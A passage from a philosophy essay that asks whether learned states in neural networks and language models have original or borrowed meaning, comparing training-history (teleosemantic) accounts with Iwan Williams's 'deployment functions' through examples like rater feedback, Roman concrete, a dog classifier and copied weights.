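A model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to learning about gravity from the movements of the moon. They treat reference as one optional aspect of meaning, so in their view the octopus lacks something, such as knowledge of what coconuts look like, but not all meaning.

A state's relations to other states inside the model don't depend on a reader, so they could be a kind of original meaning. But the same relations may fit several subject matters, just as Haugeland's machine would have fitted anything with the structure of arithmetic. An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick illustrates both points. They gave GPT-3 small grids of 0s with a single 1, along with a few examples that described where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could correctly use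 "south" and "west", because it had learned from text how the directions relate to each other.

But the model could also adapt when the researchers rotated the grids so that the examples no longer matched our ordinary directions. Evidently its knowledge of how north relates to south did not tie "north" to one direction on the grid, so the examples had to. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the examples merely enriched a concept that was already meaningful, which seems reasonable. But original intentionality is aboutness, and before the model saw the examples, nothing in the relations between directions made "north" about one side of the grid rather than another.

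### Feedback from people

Developers usually continue training a model after pre-training. In one common method, people rank the model's answers, typically using truthfulness as one criterion, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this stage can give a model's states functions that concern the world, because training preserves states that help produce true answers by carrying information about the world. On this view, a model that gives a false answer has failed to perform a function that training gave it.

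Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, the further training after pre-training, should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since it is a marginal stage and pre-training is what made the models impressive. But the amount of training is not the right test, because the size of a change does not determine whether it gives something a function. In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

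A better objection is that this history depends on the human raters for its link to the world, much as the dog classifier depended on its labellers. Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions and share a misconception about ten of them. A model that always gives the true answer gets 90 approvals, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe gets 100. Training therefore favours the raters' opinions, as it favoured the diary over the bowl.

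The reward model adds a further step between the raters and the language model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an approach that counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Taken literally, this means that success is a high score from the reward model, whatever the raters would have said. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that tracking the facts is still the best way to get high scores, because the raters are mostly right. But this is the same argument from means to ends, so feedback from raters strengthens the case that the model has states about the world without changing the form of that case.

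They also suggest, more tentatively, that a few examples in a prompt could give a model a temporary function. Patel and Pavlick's examples set a standard for what counts as "north" on a grid. But the weights don't change, so nothing remains once the conversation ends. On Dretske's account, that looks more like using an ability than acquiring one.

### Feedback from the task

A reader commenting on the 2026 post objected that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they behave well. People judge success in both cases, so the reader asked whether something other than human judgement was needed. But setting a goal is different from judging whether the machine has reached it. Raters do both, whereas when a model learns to write programs by running them, people choose the task and the computer determines whether the program works. If the model is wrong about what a file contains, the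 program may crash, whatever anyone believes about the file.

The 2026 post gives the examples of Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, robot models trained on images and language together with the robot's bodily states and actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some internal states in these systems survive because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". They contrast these systems with SayCan, an earlier system that connected a finished language model to a robot. The robot's actions never changed the language model's weights, so having a body gave the model's states no new functions.

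This kind of training comes closest to what happened to the rat, but it covers only some subjects. A robot can drop a cup and a program can fail to open a file, but no action will reveal that a model has the wrong island for Napoleon's exile. Its states about Elba still depend on what people have written, even if its states about cups do not. A single model might therefore have states about the world in one domain and states about text in another.

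Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may be "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are a mild example, since people can understand them. A robot that learns to pick up cups might have a state for whatever it can grip and lift, which would include some vases but exclude a cup glued to the table.

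## 2024–2026: training history or present use?

Suppose a café buys the robot that learned to pick up cups and uses it to find out which tables need clearing. One of the robot's internal states is set off by anything it can grip and lift. When a vase sets it off, the café's owner will call this an error, although the robot was also rewarded for picking up vases in training. Teleosemantic accounts of trained networks imply that the owner is wrong, because they base a state's content on training. A newer proposal bases it on present use, which would make the owner right. If the proposal is correct, people can give a learned state its content without having programmed it or even knowing that it exists. Searle's objection that a machine's meaning is borrowed from people would then apply to learning machines as well.

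Philosophers also disagree about how ordinary artefacts get their functions. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists accounts that base function on designers' intentions, users' goals, an object's history of selection and use, or its role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in an email system.

### Parts that nobody designed

A clockmaker puts a spring in a clock because she believes it will drive the hands, so driving the hands is the spring's function. In "Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?" (2024), the philosopher Hurshman argued that the parts of an opaque neural network cannot get functions this way. Engineers usually have no beliefs about how a given hidden unit works, so they can't intend it to do anything in particular.

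This argument might appeal to people who think learning produces original meaning, because a unit's function can hardly derive from engineers' plans if they had no plans for that unit.

But people can give something a job without knowing what the job involves. A manager who tells a new assistant to do whatever keeps the shop running has given the assistant a job, even without knowing that it will include jiggling a fuse every morning. Perhaps engineers who want a network to recognise dogs give its units jobs in the same way.

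### Roman concrete

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, developed a reply of this kind in a conference talk that the programme of ESPP (2026) lists for 2 July. PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* lists nine publications but no longer version of the talk. Its abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, defines "deployment functions" in two steps:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
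2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. If one of its internal states helps it answer by carrying information about grapefruits, then that state represents grapefruits, even if nobody has noticed it.

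Williams compares such states to certain minerals in ancient Roman concrete. The concrete is unusually durable in seawater, partly because these minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so Williams concludes that forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

This is a good reply to Hurshman because it shows that a part can have a function even if people don't know about the part. It helps less in deciding between use and history. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because their harbours lasted, the plates helped to explain why later concrete contained the same minerals, so the minerals would have an etiological function as well. To separate the two views, we have to imagine the first batch anyone poured into the sea. Its minerals already had a function on Williams's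 account, but not on an etiological account, because they had no record of success.

We can apply the second step of the definition to the dog classifier by examining a unit that responds to fur. If the classifier answers "dog" whenever this unit is on, it gets 940 of the 1,000 photographs right. With the unit disabled, it never answers "dog" and gets only the 510 pictures without dogs right. The unit therefore contributes to recognising dogs. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly holds that to judge whether a network fulfils its function, we must take it apart and see what its components contribute.

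But this doesn't tell us whether the unit contributes by carrying information about dogs or about fur. Both descriptions are true, and disabling the unit removes both kinds of information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Williams and seven co-authors, reports a similar criticism, that one research technique cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that accompanies it. Deployment functions may favour dogs, since users care about dogs, but Williams would need a further rule to exclude fur.

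Williams's definition also allows a system to have more than one function, because designers and users may want different things. This is a strength in one respect, because the definition does not rely on makers alone. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that the common view that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions is "fatally flawed".

### What interpretability researchers need

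Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. Williams argues that a theory of function suited to their work should meet three requirements.

The first is that parts can fail. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to an ability of the larger system. On its own, this definition provides no standard of failure. A cracked tile contributes to a roof's ability to let in rain, but nobody thinks the tile is supposed to do that. A deployment function does provide a standard, because people want the system to behave in a certain way. Searle could have accepted this part of the account, since he thought all functions depend on what conscious observers value.

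The second requirement, that states can misrepresent, follows from the first, since a unit can fail at the function of carrying information about dogs.

Williams accepts that etiological functions also satisfy these two requirements, but argues that only deployment functions satisfy the third, explanatory relevance. Researchers look for representations to predict failures, repair them and build models that serve people better. Williams calls these concerns "largely ahistorical" because they are about the task people use a model for now, which may differ from the one training rewarded. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, gives the practical example of finding hidden biases in tools for clinical decisions.

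This third claim is the weakest part of the argument. Two networks with the same weights will respond to a picture in the same way, whatever their histories, so someone who knows the weights doesn't need the history to predict the response. But the users' aims don't help to predict it either, although they determine which responses count as failures. The history can explain where a failure came from and suggest how to prevent another.

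Suppose the network that learned to recognise quarters from pictures on blue felt now runs in a vending machine, where coins slide past on white plastic. The state that responds to blue no longer helps it recognise quarters, so the state has no deployment function and, on Williams's account, represents nothing. Then a blue sweet wrapper gets stuck in the slot, and the machine starts accepting slugs. A researcher would want to report that the network represents blue and treats it as evidence of a quarter. Williams's account rules out this description, but an etiological theory allows it, because the state gained its influence during training by indicating blue.

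Williams could reply that the researcher only needs to say that the state *responds* to blue, and that is probably enough to repair the machine. But if researchers can explain failures without attributing content, it is less clear why they need a theory of content to explain successes.

### Is the meaning borrowed after all?

If deployment functions fix the content of a network's states, that content seems to be derived, though Williams's abstract does not discuss original intentionality. If a state is about dogs because people use the network to find dogs, then its being about dogs consists partly in those people's aims, which are themselves about dogs. The content would then be derived in the stronger of the two senses, which fits a printed word but not a child's belief about Napoleon. Learning would explain why the state carries information about dogs, but would not make its meaning original.

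Such content would still not be arbitrary, because people decide what they want the system to do but not which components contribute to it. If someone uses the dog classifier to choose lottery numbers, no unit helps to pick winning numbers, so no unit represents them.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes functions of Dretske's kind as part of the natural world, "not relative to some person". Deployment functions are relative to people, so using them to explain people's own thoughts would be circular. Williams avoids this problem by limiting the theory to AI systems and assuming that their users' aims are already about something.

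An internal state that has a deployment function can also have a meaning of its own. Under Williams's definition, the police dog's internal sign of marijuana would have the deployment function of carrying information about marijuana. But the dog's own training may have made the same state mean that a biscuit is coming. If the dog smells marijuana when the officer has no biscuits, the state is right by the officer's standard and wrong by the dog's. Similarly, a person's job may give their opinions about wine a commercial use, but their employer's aims don't determine what those opinions are about.

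So it seems a state in a network could have both kinds of content. To show that learned states have only derived content, a critic would have to show that deployment functions are the only functions that fix content in AI systems. Williams's argument shows at most that these functions suit the purposes of interpretability researchers, and a theory can suit those purposes without excluding another kind of content.

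Another reason Williams gives for looking to people's intentions is that AI systems are artefacts, not organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard definition of an artefact, an object made intentionally for a purpose, back to Aristotle. He thought natural things have their origin in themselves, whereas a product of craft originates in a form in the craftsperson's mind. A trained network fits the modern definition, but its individual states fit Aristotle's account badly, because nobody had their form in mind before training produced them.

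### Trained on text, used for answers

The network discussed earlier learned to predict an owner's diary of pellets in a bowl. The owner never recorded the last pellet, so the entry for two pellets read "two food none none". A neighbour now uses the network to check whether any food is left. After "two food", the network's internal count is zero and its answer is no, but one pellet is still in the bowl.

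If present use fixes content, the count is about pellets and is wrong. If training history fixes content, the count is about the diary and is right. The second view may seem perverse, since the neighbour asked about food and got a false answer. A defender can explain the false answer quite well by comparing the network to a clerk who reads out the stock ledger when a customer asks what is in the warehouse. The clerk reads the ledger correctly, and the mistake is to treat the ledger as a reliable guide to the warehouse.

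The present-use view also has an awkward result. The count changes meaning when the neighbour starts using the network, although nothing inside the network changes. Williams could fairly reply that the coin detector also changed meaning when it arrived in Panama, but the coin detector was Dennett's standard example of borrowed meaning.

The choice matters less for real chatbots, since developers usually fine-tune them to give answers that people rate highly. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the etiological approach, acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. Cojocariu's objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) is more general. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures without language, whose states helped them feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that it becomes less convincing when the selection is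 for adequate language. That would count against the training-history view, but it gives Williams little support, because Cojocariu thinks grounding requires an organism with concerns of its own.

### One set of weights, two firms

Suppose a pet-food company uses the dog classifier to count dogs in photographs of parks, and a clothing retailer uses the same weights to check whether garments contain fur. The fur unit was wrong about the 40 wolves and rugs in the original pictures by the pet-food company's standard, but right by the retailer's.

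Both firms might even send the same picture of a rug to the same computer, which analyses it once and returns the result to each. On the present-use view, a single state on a single occasion is then both false and true. Williams can avoid a contradiction by saying that the state is about dogs for one firm and about fur for the other, but this makes its content look even more like that of a printed word, such as "gift", which means a present to an English reader and poison to a German one.

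On the training-history view, the state has the same content for both firms. If that content is dogs, the unit misrepresents a fur coat even when the retailer is satisfied with the result. This is odd but not absurd, because people can use another creature's mistakes. A farmer whose dog barks at hedgehogs as though they were foxes can use the barking to find hedgehogs. The harder problem for this view is to say whether training made the unit about dogs, fur or labels, whereas the two firms know what they want from it.

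### A network that nobody uses

A file of weights on a disk does not respond to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish these lasting weights from activations, the temporary patterns that arise when the network processes an input, and attribute representation to the activations. Both views can therefore agree that a stored network represents nothing while it is not running.

But suppose a student trains a dog classifier, connects it to a camera at her window and forgets about it. It keeps classifying whatever passes, though nobody reads the results and it controls nothing. On the training-history view, its states still have content and are sometimes wrong. This may seem to attribute content too readily, but a defender can reply, as with AlexNet, that the states have content without being beliefs.

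The implications of the present-use view depend on whether the student's original purpose still counts. Williams's definition includes designing a system to do something as well as using it, so the classifier may keep its function, just as a forgotten fire extinguisher is still for putting out fires. But then the content of its states depends on a past intention rather than present use. If only present use counts, the classifier's states stopped being about dogs when the student forgot about it.

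That is easy to accept about a classifier but harder about Dennett's robot, which protects a sleeper for four centuries. Suppose the sleeper dies in 2200 and the robot doesn't detect it. The robot continues to avoid floods and look for energy exactly as before. It would be very strange if its states were about floods until the sleeper died and about nothing afterwards. A defender of deployment functions could again appeal to the original design, or could allow that the robot's long experience has given its states functions of their own. The second reply seems better to me, but it accepts that history can fix content too.

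### Copied weights

Companies normally train a language model on one group of machines and then run copies on many others, so nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot is using a machine that did none of the learning. If original meaning requires a state to gain its influence through the system's *own* learning, as Dretske's account suggests, then these copies lack original meaning, though the machines that did the training may have had it with exactly the same weights.

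A possible reply uses the bell-and-bowl device. Suppose the programmer who drew 0.8 from a hat had instead copied it from a trained device, without knowing what the number does. The explanation of why her device has this weight would then include bells and meals, but not anyone's beliefs about them. Copying preserves the connection that mattered to Dretske, although "own learning" then has to include learning by the device the weight came from.

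*The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses the more extreme case of Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. A copied network has a stronger claim to settled content because its resemblance to the trained one is not accidental. If a network has a billion weights, each with 65,536 possible values, the probability of matching a trained one by chance is 1 in 65,536^1,000,000,000.

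If such a match did occur, the network's states would have no content on the training-history view, but on the present-use view they would have content as soon as somebody used the network. The present-use view seems more natural to an engineer, who could find no difference between the files. A defender of the training-history view can reply that a dent left by wind in the sand isn't a footprint, even if it looks exactly like one.

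The two views also disagree about an ordinary copy in a new setting. Suppose someone installs a device with the copied weight of 0.8 in a house where the bell rings only when the post arrives, and the owner uses the device's movement as a signal to collect her letters. If its learning rule still runs, the device stops responding after a few empty bowls, as it did when the owner rang for rain. If the weight is fixed, it drives to the bowl whenever the post comes. On the present-use view, its detector is now about the post and is always right, whereas on the training-history view it is about food and is always wrong. The owner's purpose explains why she keeps the device, but only the meals in the first house explain why it drives to the bowl rather than to the door.
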